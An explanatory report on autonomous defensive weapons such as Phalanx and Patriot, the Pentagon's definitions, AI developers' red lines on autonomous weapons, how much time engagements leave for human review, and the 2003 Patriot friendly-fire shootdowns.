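# Defensive weapons that act faster than human review, and AI developers' red lines on autonomous weapons

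## Red lines, autonomous weapons and defensive systems

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Engagement covers everything from detecting a target to firing on it and judging the result. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly to protect ships, bases and vehicles against missiles and rockets, and more recently against drones. In February 2026 two American AI developers, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), publicly ruled out the use of their models to run autonomous weapons. Such limits, known as red lines, raise a problem of classification, because long-used defensive weapons and the weapons the developers ruled out can fall under the same definition.

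The clearest example is the gun that US Navy ships carry as their last protection against missiles. The Phalanx Close-In Weapon System is a radar-guided 20-millimetre Gatling gun that first went to sea in 1980. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it can search for a threat, evaluate it, track it, fire on it and assess the kill, all by itself. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, which comes to about twenty seconds of shooting. A sailor normally controls it directly. But when more threats arrive than a person can track, as Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains, the operator can switch on an automatic mode that engages them faster than a human could. (Michael Horowitz is a political scientist whose office at the Pentagon rewrote its policy on these weapons.)

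On the night of 30 January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely shot down an anti-ship cruise missile that Houthi forces in Yemen had fired towards the Red Sea, according to CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the region. A defence official confirmed that the missile had come within a nautical mile and that the ship used its Phalanx to stop it (Navy Times, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, 2024). *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) gives a speed of around 1,100 kilometres an hour for one type of Houthi cruise missile. At that speed, a missile covers the last nautical mile in about six seconds.

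Navy Times did not report whether a sailor fired the burst or the gun was on automatic. If it was on automatic, someone on the ship had decided earlier that the gun should shoot at whatever met its criteria, and nobody approved the shot at this particular missile. The gun was then operating as an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. A red line against "fully autonomous weapons", read literally and using that definition, would cover the gun that saved a ship with some 300 people aboard.

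AI developers' red lines do not affect existing Phalanx systems, which worked long before large AI models existed. As of April 2026, there was no public evidence that the Pentagon was using Claude or any other frontier model (the most capable general-purpose AI systems) inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The red lines matter for newer defences whose builders might want such a model to sort radar contacts, choose among interceptors or give the order to fire.

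### Three classes of weapon

The Pentagon's definitions come from Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose current version dates from 2023. The definitions depend on who picks the target.

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The system may find and identify possible targets, rank them by priority, choose when to fire and guide the missile to its target. A "fire and forget" missile that nobody can recall still counts as semi-autonomous if the crew launches it so that its seeker will most likely find only the target they chose.

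An autonomous weapon system selects the targets as well. The boundary depends on the glossary's definition of a specific target group, which includes a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. A sailor who switches the Phalanx to automatic chooses a kind of target, roughly anything fast heading toward the ship, and lets the gun select the individual targets, so the gun counts as autonomous.

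An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon system whose operator can watch it and stop it but need not approve each engagement. The Department of Defense requires these systems to be designed so that operators can intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Meeting that requirement does not guarantee that a person could intervene in the six seconds that Gravely had.

The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon by what it *can* do, so a system with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes counts as autonomous. A Phalanx qualifies even if it is only ever operated under direct control. The definition does not mention AI, as Gregory Allen pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published in 2022 by the Washington think tank CSIS. His example was the Israeli Harpy, a decades-old drone that needs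 only ordinary software to circle for up to nine hours until it detects an enemy radar's emissions and then dive on the source.

Some philosophers draw the boundary elsewhere. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) reserves the word "autonomous" for weapons complex enough that, even when they work perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what they will attack and why. He chose this wording partly to exclude the Phalanx, which he considers merely automatic. But his standard example of a truly autonomous weapon is one whose behaviour comes largely from machine learning. If a learned model controlled the same gun and did the same job, the gun could become the kind of weapon that worries him. An AI developer's only product is learned models, so Sparrow's definition would exempt less of its work on defensive weapons than it seems to.

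The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the official terms to a second set used alongside them. A semi-autonomous weapon has a "human in the loop", who selects the targets. An operator-supervised weapon has a "human on the loop", who monitors it and can halt an engagement. The primer equates "human out of the loop" with "full autonomy", in which the weapon selects and engages targets with no further human intervention.

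The Congressional Research Service contrasts supervised weapons with autonomous ones, while the Pentagon's glossary counts supervised weapons as autonomous. A Phalanx on automatic, with a sailor watching, is thus both "on the loop" and an autonomous weapon. Anthropic's chief executive explained his company's refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (a secondary name that the Department of Defense has used since 2025). Amodei (2026) described fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selection and engagement. A gun with a sailor at the stop button may well fall outside Anthropic's red line on that wording, but it falls inside if the wording is read with the Pentagon's glossary.

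Horowitz would drop the "loop" terms because he thinks they suggest that a human continuously watches each use of force, which does not happen even with ordinary guided missiles. He would rather ask where human judgment enters. For the Phalanx, he finds that it enters when a commander authorises the system's use to protect the ship and when an operator switches it to automatic. This better describes what people do on a ship, but it leaves open whether a judgment made when the system is switched to automatic is good enough for whatever flies into range ten minutes later.

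### The main defensive systems

Close-in guns are the oldest family. The naval Phalanx has a land version, C-RAM (for Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar), which protects bases. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article for the US Navy, describes a third version, SeaRAM, which replaces the gun with a missile launcher to reach further. The article calls the whole family a response to threats too fast for people to react to. The Phalanx can fire without a person approving each shot, and the other two use the sensors and fire control that make this possible.

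American destroyers and cruisers use the Aegis combat system, as do several allied navies. It connects a ship's radars, computers and missiles, and works at much longer range than the guns. The crew can set criteria in advance, and in the most automatic mode Aegis fires on any track that meets them unless somebody intervenes.

On land, the US Army's Patriot batteries defend an area against aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. Patriot has one mode in which the operator approves each launch and another in which the operator can only veto it. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft. Israel's Iron Dome defends against shorter-range rockets. It calculates where each rocket will land and fires interceptors only at those heading for places the army wants to protect. According to most public descriptions, a soldier approves the launch, relying on a calculation that nobody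 could do by hand.

Trophy, also Israeli, protects tanks and other armoured vehicles. Its radar detects an incoming rocket or anti-tank missile, and the system fires a burst of projectiles to destroy the weapon close to the vehicle. Once the crew switches it on, Trophy fires automatically, because a rocket-propelled grenade launched from a hundred metres away arrives in under a second.

Counter-drone weapons are the newest and most varied family. They include radar-directed guns, lasers, and small interceptor drones that ram the attacker or explode beside it. Many need a person to confirm the target. With interceptor drones, a pilot commonly selects the attacker and automatic guidance takes over for the final approach, which makes the weapon semi-autonomous. Other counter-drone weapons can run without approval of each shot, and the reasons for requiring a person's approval have not always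 been technical. In 2021 a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that policy required him to have a human authorise the engagement. Allen, in the CSIS article, pointed out that no such rule existed, and that the policy expressly exempted this use of autonomy from the approval by top officials that other autonomous weapons need.

Weapons that can fire without a human decision on each target are ordinary military equipment. Allen counted missile defences among the autonomous weapons that dozens of militaries already use with broad acceptance.

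### Two grounds for a red line

A developer's red line is a use of its models that it says it will not permit. The developer may state it in a published policy or a contract, or enforce it through technical limits on where and how the model runs. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes all three. The company states as a principle that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons systems, and the contract includes a clause on the subject. OpenAI also supplies its models only through the cloud, reasoning that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board.

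People may hold the same red line for different reasons. Amodei's stated reason for the one on fully autonomous weapons is that the technology is not reliable enough yet. He allows that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", says that today's frontier systems are too unreliable to power them, and reports that Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them. His other red line, against mass domestic surveillance, rests on democratic values, so better engineering would not change it. An objection based on reliability no longer applies once the technology is reliable enough, and it applies more strongly to some weapons than to others. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues more generally that unreliability limits how, when and where armed forces may use such weapons, but does not support a blanket conclusion about all of them.

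The other ground is that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however well it performs. In 2019 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called machines with the power to take lives without human involvement "morally repugnant". In a philosophical version of this objection, Sparrow argues that the rules about whom one may attack in war rest on respect for the enemy's humanity, and that a machine which selects people for death fails to show that respect. He concedes that the strongest form of the argument requires us to think of the robot itself as the killer. If the robot is only the means by which a commander kills, the argument has to rely on conventions about what such a killing expresses.

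In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) asks whether only weapons programmed to attack human beings are morally repugnant, and notes that this would leave room for weapons that attack a tank, a missile or a submarine. If the objection rests on the respect owed to people, an automatic defence against unmanned missiles looks acceptable, but an automatic weapon against infantry stays unacceptable even if it never makes a mistake.

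The reliability argument permits a missile defence system only if tests show that it is reliable, and a weapon used against infantry could in theory meet that condition too. In practice, the missile defence is much closer to meeting it. Horowitz's rule of thumb is that autonomy is easier to justify the "cleaner" the battlefield is. He thinks it is far easier to show that a weapon can recognise enemy ships and aircraft than to show that it can tell which people are lawful targets. Sparrow, a critic of these weapons, accepts that confining them to narrow domains makes it much easier to tell targets apart.

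SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, asked in an interview who could oppose a laser that shoots down drones by itself over a base full of sleeping soldiers. Someone who objects only to machines killing people would accept the laser, but someone who worries about reliability will want to know what else flies over the base and how often the system mistakes a friendly helicopter for a drone.

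The helicopter is also a problem for the principle. Military policy defines materiel targets as objects rather than people, but objects can have people in them. The current Phalanx can engage aircraft, helicopters and small boats. If it fires at an attacking jet, it is unclear whether it has selected a machine or a pilot. If it fires at a friendly jet by mistake, it can kill a person even though nobody programmed it to. Leveringhaus thinks deaths of the second kind, which are side effects, are the more serious moral problem with autonomous weapons. He finds none of the three main arguments for repugnance sufficient and objects instead to the weapons' unpredictability, which is close to Amodei's objection.

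It seems to me too quick, however, to infer that

 a good test record would settle the matter for defensive systems. The record has to come from the conditions in which the weapon will fight, and those include crowded skies and enemies who try to deceive it.

Whether defence needs an exception from the red line depends just as much on time. If a person has time to approve each shot, a semi-autonomous weapon is enough and no exception is needed. Otherwise, the case for an exception depends on how well the system distinguishes a missile from a friendly aircraft, and on what a human supervisor adds. A sailor with a veto may catch an error, but may also have only six seconds to decide and a screen showing the same wrong label the computer is using.

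An exception for "defensive weapons" is also hard to word, because "defensive" describes a purpose and a weapon built for one purpose can often serve another. In an email quoted in The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026), Michael told Amodei that his department recognises no distinction between defensive and offensive weapons. If he is right, such an exception could cover any weapon, and a workable one would have to specify conditions that an outsider could check: what the weapon may shoot at, where, and whether an attack is already under way.

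## How much time a defensive engagement leaves for human review

The time available for a person to review a shot depends on when the sensors first detect the threat and how much of the remaining time the equipment needs. A cruise missile covers its last nautical mile in about six seconds, but a ship's crew may have been watching it for a minute before that.

### The engagement sequence

An engagement has seven steps. A sensor, usually a radar, detects an object. The system tracks it by combining successive detections into an estimate of its position, course and speed. It then classifies the object as hostile, friendly or unknown. A person or a computer decides whether to shoot. The weapon fires, the interceptor (a missile or a stream of shells) flies out to meet the threat, and the sensors check whether it hit. If it missed and time remains, the sequence repeats from the decision step.

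Defensive weapons can classify targets quickly because they can use crude criteria. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that the Phalanx gun relies on whether an object is coming closer, whether its path leads to the ship, and how fast it is moving. Many missile defence systems add IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio exchange by which an aircraft shows that it is friendly. Few close-in guns have IFF, and in practice it can confirm that an aircraft is friendly but not that it is hostile. SIPRI gives a time of six seconds from detection to launch for Rapier, then Britain's main air-defence missile.

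Human review comes between classification and firing. The operator has the same number of seconds to think whether the system needs approval for every launch or fires unless the operator vetoes it. But an operator who does nothing prevents the shot if approval is required and permits it if there is only a veto.

Those seconds are whatever the other steps leave over:

time for review = time to impact at detection − time for tracking and classification − interceptor flight time − time from the last useful intercept point to impact

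The last useful intercept point is the closest distance at which destroying the threat still protects the ship. It lies some distance from the ship because, as *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (Ousborne, 1993) points out, debris from a very close intercept can still cause damage.

Human review also lets a missile get closer to the ship before an interceptor can reach it. Boord and Hoffman's textbook *Missile Defense Problem* gives the example of a missile that radar detects at 56 kilometres and an interceptor that launches ten seconds later. If both fly at Mach 1 (about 340 metres a second), they meet 26 kilometres from the ship. If the missile flies at Mach 3 and the interceptor still flies at Mach 1, they meet at 11 kilometres. Adding twenty seconds of human review to the ten-second delay would move these meeting points in to about 23 and 6 kilometres. The crew could still shoot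 the missile down, but would have less room for a second attempt.

### A missile that comes over the horizon

Few ships would detect a low-flying missile at 56 kilometres. Radar waves travel almost straight while the Earth's surface curves away, so a missile close to the water stays hidden until it crosses the radar's horizon. In a standard atmosphere, the distance at which it appears is

distance in km = 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

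with both heights in metres. The constant allows for the slight downward bending of radar waves in air, and it shifts with the weather and the location.

A radar 20 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying 5 metres above the water from up to about 28 kilometres away. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second, just below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 92 seconds, and one travelling at 850 metres a second covers it in about 32. The same radar could detect a missile 56 kilometres away only if it were flying more than 80 metres above the sea.

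To estimate the time left for human review, suppose that tracking and classification take five seconds, the interceptor averages 1,000 metres a second, and the last useful intercept point is 2 kilometres from the ship. Suppose also that if the crew wants time for a second shot, it needs three seconds to assess the first.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time to impact at detection | 92 s | 32 s |
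| Tracking and classification | −5 s | −5 s |
| Interceptor flight | −2 s | −2 s |
| Missile's last 2 km | −7 s | −2 s |
| Left for review, one shot only | 78 s | 23 s |
| Left for review, with time for a second shot | 72 s | 14 s |

The slower missile leaves over a minute for review whether or not the commander keeps a second shot in reserve. Against the faster one, that reserve takes nine of the 23 seconds, and a careful commander would want it. Ousborne described radar improvements that would add a few seconds by cutting the time needed to form a track from several seconds to less than one. Whitely (2001), in *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development*, still called reaction time the critical driver in ship self-defence against the most advanced threats.

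Officers in the Red Sea have described having about this much time. Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript* records a February 2024 *60 Minutes* broadcast in which Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, said that he could see a ballistic missile one to two minutes out. That gave him 9 to 15 seconds to decide what to do. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, the deputy US commander in the region, put the time from launch to impact at about 75 seconds, in remarks quoted by The Palestine Chronicle. On those figures, the captain has between an eighth and a fifth of the missile's flight time to decide. The figures don't show whether anyone judges well in nine seconds, but American captains have had to make these decisions, and the four warships in the area had by then shot down more than a dozen such missiles.

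### Shorter and longer flights

A rocket-propelled grenade leaves far less time. The most common type leaves the launcher at 117 metres a second, and a rocket motor that ignites about 11 metres out boosts it to at most 294, according to the US Army TRADOC's *Soviet RPG-7 Antitank Grenade Launcher* (1976). At an average of 250 metres a second, a grenade fired from 100 metres away arrives in 0.4 seconds. From 300 metres, the range Soviet doctrine recommended for firing at tanks, it arrives in 1.2 seconds.

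A person can do little in 0.4 seconds. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) measured how quickly 1,469 adults pressed a button after a shape appeared on a screen. They took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after correcting for equipment delays. So a soldier who did nothing but wait for a flash could press a button before the grenade hit, but the defence would then have less than 0.2 seconds to work.

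Review requires telling one thing from another, which takes longer than pressing a button at every flash. *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* (2015), by the same team, measured this by having volunteers press one button for a blue P and another for an orange P or an F of either colour. The average response time rose to 550 milliseconds, and even the youngest group, aged 18 to 24, needed more than 470. The volunteers sat in a quiet room and knew exactly what to look for, so a vehicle crew would be slower. Even in those conditions, the volunteers pressed the wrong button about 6% of the time.

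Ships face the same problem once a missile gets past their outer defences. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* puts the gun's range at a couple of miles and the speed of supersonic anti-ship missiles at half a mile to a mile per second, so a missile that comes within range reaches the ship in two to four seconds. A crew that had 23 seconds to review an interceptor launch has almost no time to review the decision to fire the gun at the same missile.

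Mortar bombs are slower, and gravity sets a minimum flight time for a given distance. Crews fire mortars at 45 degrees or steeper, so without air resistance a bomb would stay up for at least √(2 × distance in metres ÷ 9.8) seconds, or about 29 seconds from 4 kilometres away. A radar needs some of that time to work out where the bomb will land, and the gun can reach it only near the end. If tracking and firing each take five seconds, about 19 seconds remain for human review.

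A one-way attack drone, which flies into its target and explodes, is slower still. At 50 metres a second, a plausible speed for one with a propeller, it would need more than nine minutes to cover the 28 kilometres in the horizon example. But drones are small, and a radar may not detect one until it is much closer. A drone detected at 5 kilometres would arrive in 100 seconds.

An intercontinental ballistic missile takes about half an hour to reach its target. Even if warning, tracking and the interceptor's flight take two thirds of that time, about ten minutes remain for human review.

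### Many threats at once

All these figures assume that the reviewer has only one threat to assess. Suppose instead that 24 drones come into range within 60 seconds, so close that all of them must be reviewed within that minute. If each review takes ten seconds, near the low end of the range Smith gave, one operator can review six drones in that time. Reviewing all 24 would take four operators working without a pause.

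Four operators is an optimistic minimum, because it assumes that the drones arrive evenly, one every two and a half seconds, and that no review takes longer than ten seconds. If eight drones appear together, half of them wait ten seconds for review. A team of four has no spare capacity, so it could not clear a backlog. Six operators would be busy two thirds of the time, which is more realistic.

A threat's speed is a poor guide to whether a defence needs to fire without approval, because a group of slow threats can leave as little time for review as a fast one. Twenty-four drones that appear together at 5 kilometres take 100 seconds to arrive, which gives a lone operator about four seconds for each, even before any time is subtracted. A single missile at 850 metres a second leaves 23 seconds.

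A slow object can also take longer to judge. Flying fast and straight at a ship is evidence of an attack, and the Phalanx relies on that evidence. An object at 50 metres a second could be a drone or a light aircraft. Ousborne described coastal waters as full of commercial air traffic, where crews struggle to tell hostile tracks from neutral ones. If each review takes twenty seconds instead of ten, reviewing the 24 drones takes eight operators.

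But removing human review helps only if the weapons can keep up with the attack. Boord and Hoffman point out that a ship can usually launch only one interceptor at a time, and their example allows five seconds between shots. They consider missiles that arrive simultaneously from different directions the worst case for the defender's timeline. At five seconds between shots, a single launcher needs nearly two minutes to fire 24 interceptors. It could not stop 24 drones that appear together at 5 kilometres and arrive in 100 seconds, even without human review.

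Not every large attack saturates the defence, either. An article on the destroyer USS Carney in the military news site Task & Purpose describes a ten-hour Houthi attack with twelve one-way drones and two cruise missiles. At ten seconds each, reviewing all fourteen would have taken one person less than two and a half minutes in total. The attack had more than half as many threats as the 24-drone raid, but it would have put far less time pressure on the reviewer.

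### Three classes of time pressure

The cases fall into three classes, according to what a person can still decide once the attack has begun.

| Case | Time to impact at detection | What a person can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket-propelled grenade from 100 m | 0.4 s | Nothing: no review possible |
| Supersonic missile inside gun range | 2–4 s | Nothing: no review possible |
| Mortar bomb from 4 km | Under 29 s | Each shot, if threats are few |
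| Sea-skimming missile | 32–92 s | Each shot, if threats are few |
| Drone detected at 5 km | 100 s | Each shot, if threats are few |
| One intercontinental missile | About 30 min | Each shot, if threats are few |
| 24 drones together at 5 km, one operator | 100 s | The defence as a whole, not each shot |
| Large intercontinental attack with decoys | About 30 min | The defence as a whole, not each shot |

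When an engagement leaves no time for human review, the only choice is whether to have the system switched on beforehand. When there is time to review individual threats, the number that can be reviewed is the seconds available divided by the seconds per review, multiplied by the number of operators. If more threats arrive, some go without individual review. A commander can still assess the attack as a whole and authorise the system to respond if the warning came early enough.

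A weapon can move from one class to another within minutes. Whitely retells a fictional night battle that Navy personnel and engineers wrote to work out what ships needed. An aircraft leaves a stream of airliners and launches missiles at a group of American ships. The officers on watch assess the targets, engage them in semi-automatic mode, and switch to full automatic for the last kills. One ship outside the data network survives only because its system reacts automatically to a missile that got through.

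The best-known hypothetical in the dispute over AI developers' red lines gives the United States 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, SecurityWeek reported. If the 90 seconds run until impact, a person has 30 seconds for review, assuming that tracking takes 10 seconds, the interceptor flies for 40, and the last useful intercept point is 10 seconds before impact. That is at least twice what Smith had. A single hypersonic missile is therefore one of the threats that a person can review individually, though barely if the defenders want time for a second shot. If the 90 seconds already exclude those steps, the person has the full 90 seconds for review.

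If several missiles arrive at once, an operator who has thirty seconds for review and needs ten seconds per missile can handle three. A salvo of ten, or one missile among many decoys, would leave time to authorise the defence as a whole but not each shot. The operator in the scenario may also be unable to tell by eye what the object is, even with more time.

### What would buy more time

Earlier warning helps most against a single threat. Horizon distance grows with the square root of height, so a ship would have to mount its radar four times as high to double the radar's contribution to that distance, and mast height is limited. For a radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres, the horizon for the same sea-skimming missile is about 235 kilometres away. If the aircraft flies above the ship and passes on the track, the crew has 13 minutes instead of 92 seconds against the slower missile, and more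 than four and a half minutes instead of 32 seconds against the faster one.

The radar must also be powerful enough to use the longer line of sight. Boord and Hoffman note that doubling the detection range against the same target takes sixteen times the power. No radar can give earlier warning of a grenade fired from across the street, because there is no attack to detect until someone pulls the trigger.

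After an object is detected, the reviewer still needs some reason to think it is hostile. In Whitely's story, the ships track the aircraft all along as "unknown, assumed friendly", and its label changes only when it leaves the airliners, so the useful time for review starts only then.

Crews get some warning from the enemy's habits. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez, who commanded the carrier group in the Red Sea, said in Rev's transcript that his crews would detect a reconnaissance drone and face a missile attack five or ten minutes later. That gives a commander time to decide whether to switch the ship's defences to automatic, but it does not help anyone review a particular missile, because none has been launched yet.

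Adding operators lets a crew review more targets, but it doesn't shorten the review of any one target. Four people can review 24 drones in a minute, yet a single missile takes them as long to review as it would take one person. Each operator also needs a display, the authority to approve a shot, and some way to avoid sending two interceptors after one drone while another gets through.

Batch approval helps most against a swarm. If an operator can approve eight drones together after twenty seconds of study, one person can deal with all 24 in the minute. But the operator is judging the formation rather than each aircraft, so a friendly aircraft that strays into the group is approved with the rest. The Pentagon could classify the system as semi-autonomous if the operator approves those eight drones, because they are a specific target group. If the operator instead approves whatever arrives from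 the east in the next ten minutes, the Pentagon would classify the system as autonomous, like a Phalanx on automatic.

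## How Patriot batteries came to shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003

During the first two weeks of the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. Lack of time was only part of the cause. The soldiers who shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, at least four times as long as Commander Smith had against a ballistic missile in the Red Sea. They fired because their computer had labelled the jet as a missile, and they had little reason, from their equipment, orders or training, to doubt the label.

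### How Patriot tells missiles from aircraft

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station, where two soldiers watch the radar screens. As MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) explains, the computer calculates each object's altitude, speed and path, classifies it as a friendly or hostile aircraft or a type of missile, and shows the result as an icon. The news agency UPI (2003) reported that the system could handle 90 to 125 tracks at once. Two people cannot examine that many tracks closely, so they depend on the icons.

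The computer also sends aircraft an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a radio called a transponder answers. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry into the Tornado's loss, lists a missing reply among the features by which Patriot recognised a hostile missile. If a transponder was broken, the computer therefore lacked proof that the aircraft was friendly and also treated the missing reply as evidence that it was a missile.

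Patriot's semi-automatic mode requires approval of each launch, while its automatic mode leaves the operator only a veto. In either mode, the operator can abort a missile in flight. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where aircraft and missiles share the sky and mistakes are more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, crews had guidance not to use automatic mode.

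In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for a person to take part in each step. Hawley says the Army came home trusting the mode too much. His main objection to its design is that it has few points at which an operator can influence an engagement without taking it over.

The rules of engagement also limited when a battery could fire. UPI describes three settings. Under "weapons hold", a crew may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at targets it has positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, Patriot's job in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned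 role against aircraft, but it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, asked UPI why the batteries were targeting any aircraft, given that Iraq flew none during the war. The crews thought they were targeting missiles, because the system had labelled one jet an anti-radiation missile and the other a ballistic missile. The rules allowed them to shoot at both kinds.

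### The Tornado

A Patriot missile hit ZG710, a Royal Air Force Tornado with a crew of two, as it was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The strike came at 23:48 GMT on 22 March, which was 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait, so sources differ on the date.

The pilot had just begun his descent from about 18,000 feet when the battery's screen showed the jet as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the radar. The battery queried it by IFF and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They launched, killing both airmen instantly. FlightGlobal gives the range as 25 kilometres and describes the operators as newly trained. The Ministry of Defence calls them fully trained, but says their training covered generic threats rather than Iraqi ones and did not focus on spotting false alarms.

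The computer's criteria were broad because the programmers had based them on the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. A jet descending towards an airfield happened to fit them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

IFF failed on both the Tornado and the Patriot battery. The ground crew had tested the Tornado's IFF equipment before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times, but the board found no firm evidence that the transponder answered any query during the mission. It thought a power failure was the most likely cause, and some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery could send encrypted (Mode 4) queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted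 the missing codes as a contributory factor, though having them could have helped only if Mode 1 was still working on the Tornado.

The battery also had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. Although a person decided to fire, the British summary lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the causes. The phrase there means a unit working without proper links to its headquarters, not a weapon choosing its own targets.

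The British board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the US military's own investigation attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder and found that the crew had followed the rules without negligence. The British board also found that the crew had followed the rules, but it named those rules as a cause of the shootdown.

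The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had control of the final decision to fire, and about a minute to make it. CNA (2018), a research organisation that studies military operations, describes a widespread belief that this kind of human control is the solution to the risks of autonomous weapons.

### The F-16

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the battery, damaging its radar but hurting nobody. Some accounts date this to 25 March, but a military spokesman quoted by Fox News said on the 25th that it had happened the day before.

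The Defense Science Board says the F-16 pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one. Coyle told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot did the right thing and probably knew only that a ground radar was tracking him. American pilots had reason to be nervous about their own side's radars, which regularly locked on to them.

UPI relayed a newspaper report that the battery's crew had taken cover from artillery fire and left the system in automatic mode. If so, the crew could formally veto the weapon's decision to fire, but nobody was at the controls to do it. The incident also shows that the fear behind the Tornado shootdown was reasonable in general, since an anti-radiation missile did hit a Patriot radar that week, although an American fired it.

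### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, a British group captain assured his crews that the Americans had revised their rules and that there was "no danger of inadvertent engagement", UPI reported. According to Hawley, one change was that commanders had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so that the computers could stay in automatic mode without firing until somebody returned a launcher to ready status. The commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target. But under this arrangement, an order to ready a launcher sounded like preparation and in effect gave permission to fire.

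Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White and his squadron commander were each flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. According to the military's findings, as summarised in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery reported an incoming missile near Karbala, and the battalion's command centre also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the fighting, detected the same track and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the troops it was protecting. Each report made the other units more confident that the track was a missile.

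Riggs (2004), a Dallas television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion until shortly before the incident, drew on unnamed Army sources for *Blue On Blue*. He reports that screens at the second battery, Echo, showed an unusually convincing ballistic missile track, with a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at Echo's own position. The crew could have pressed a tab to see whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked.

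The officer in charge at the command centre had ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the officer only wanted to prepare. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. White radioed that he had seen two missiles launch. UPI reports that he died six seconds later, and NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports less than ten.

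Accounts differ on who or what fired. The Washington Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 analysis in which an operator approved the computer's recommendation "without independent scrutiny". According to the official summary quoted by NBC News, the command centre ordered the battery to "launch status", two missiles then launched, and the soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining that status. The summary's wording best fits Hawley's version, in which a person gave the order that released the missiles but nobody deliberately approved an attack on this track.

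It is also unclear what the radar had detected. The military's summary says the batteries mistook White's aircraft for a missile. Hawley says there was only a false track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The interceptors were PAC-3s, which steer themselves into the target with their own seekers. With no missile there, they homed in on the F/A-18. Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and long-standing critic of Patriot, suggested to MIT Technology Review that nearby batteries had picked up each other's radar signals and matched the resulting false targets to real aircraft. If he is right, agreement between two batteries was weak evidence that a target was real, because their closeness could have caused the same error in both.

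Investigators could not determine whether the computer had mistaken the aircraft for a missile or the aircraft had merely flown near a false target, because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders were working. The difference matters for preventing a repeat. Better classification might save an aircraft in the first case but does less in the second.

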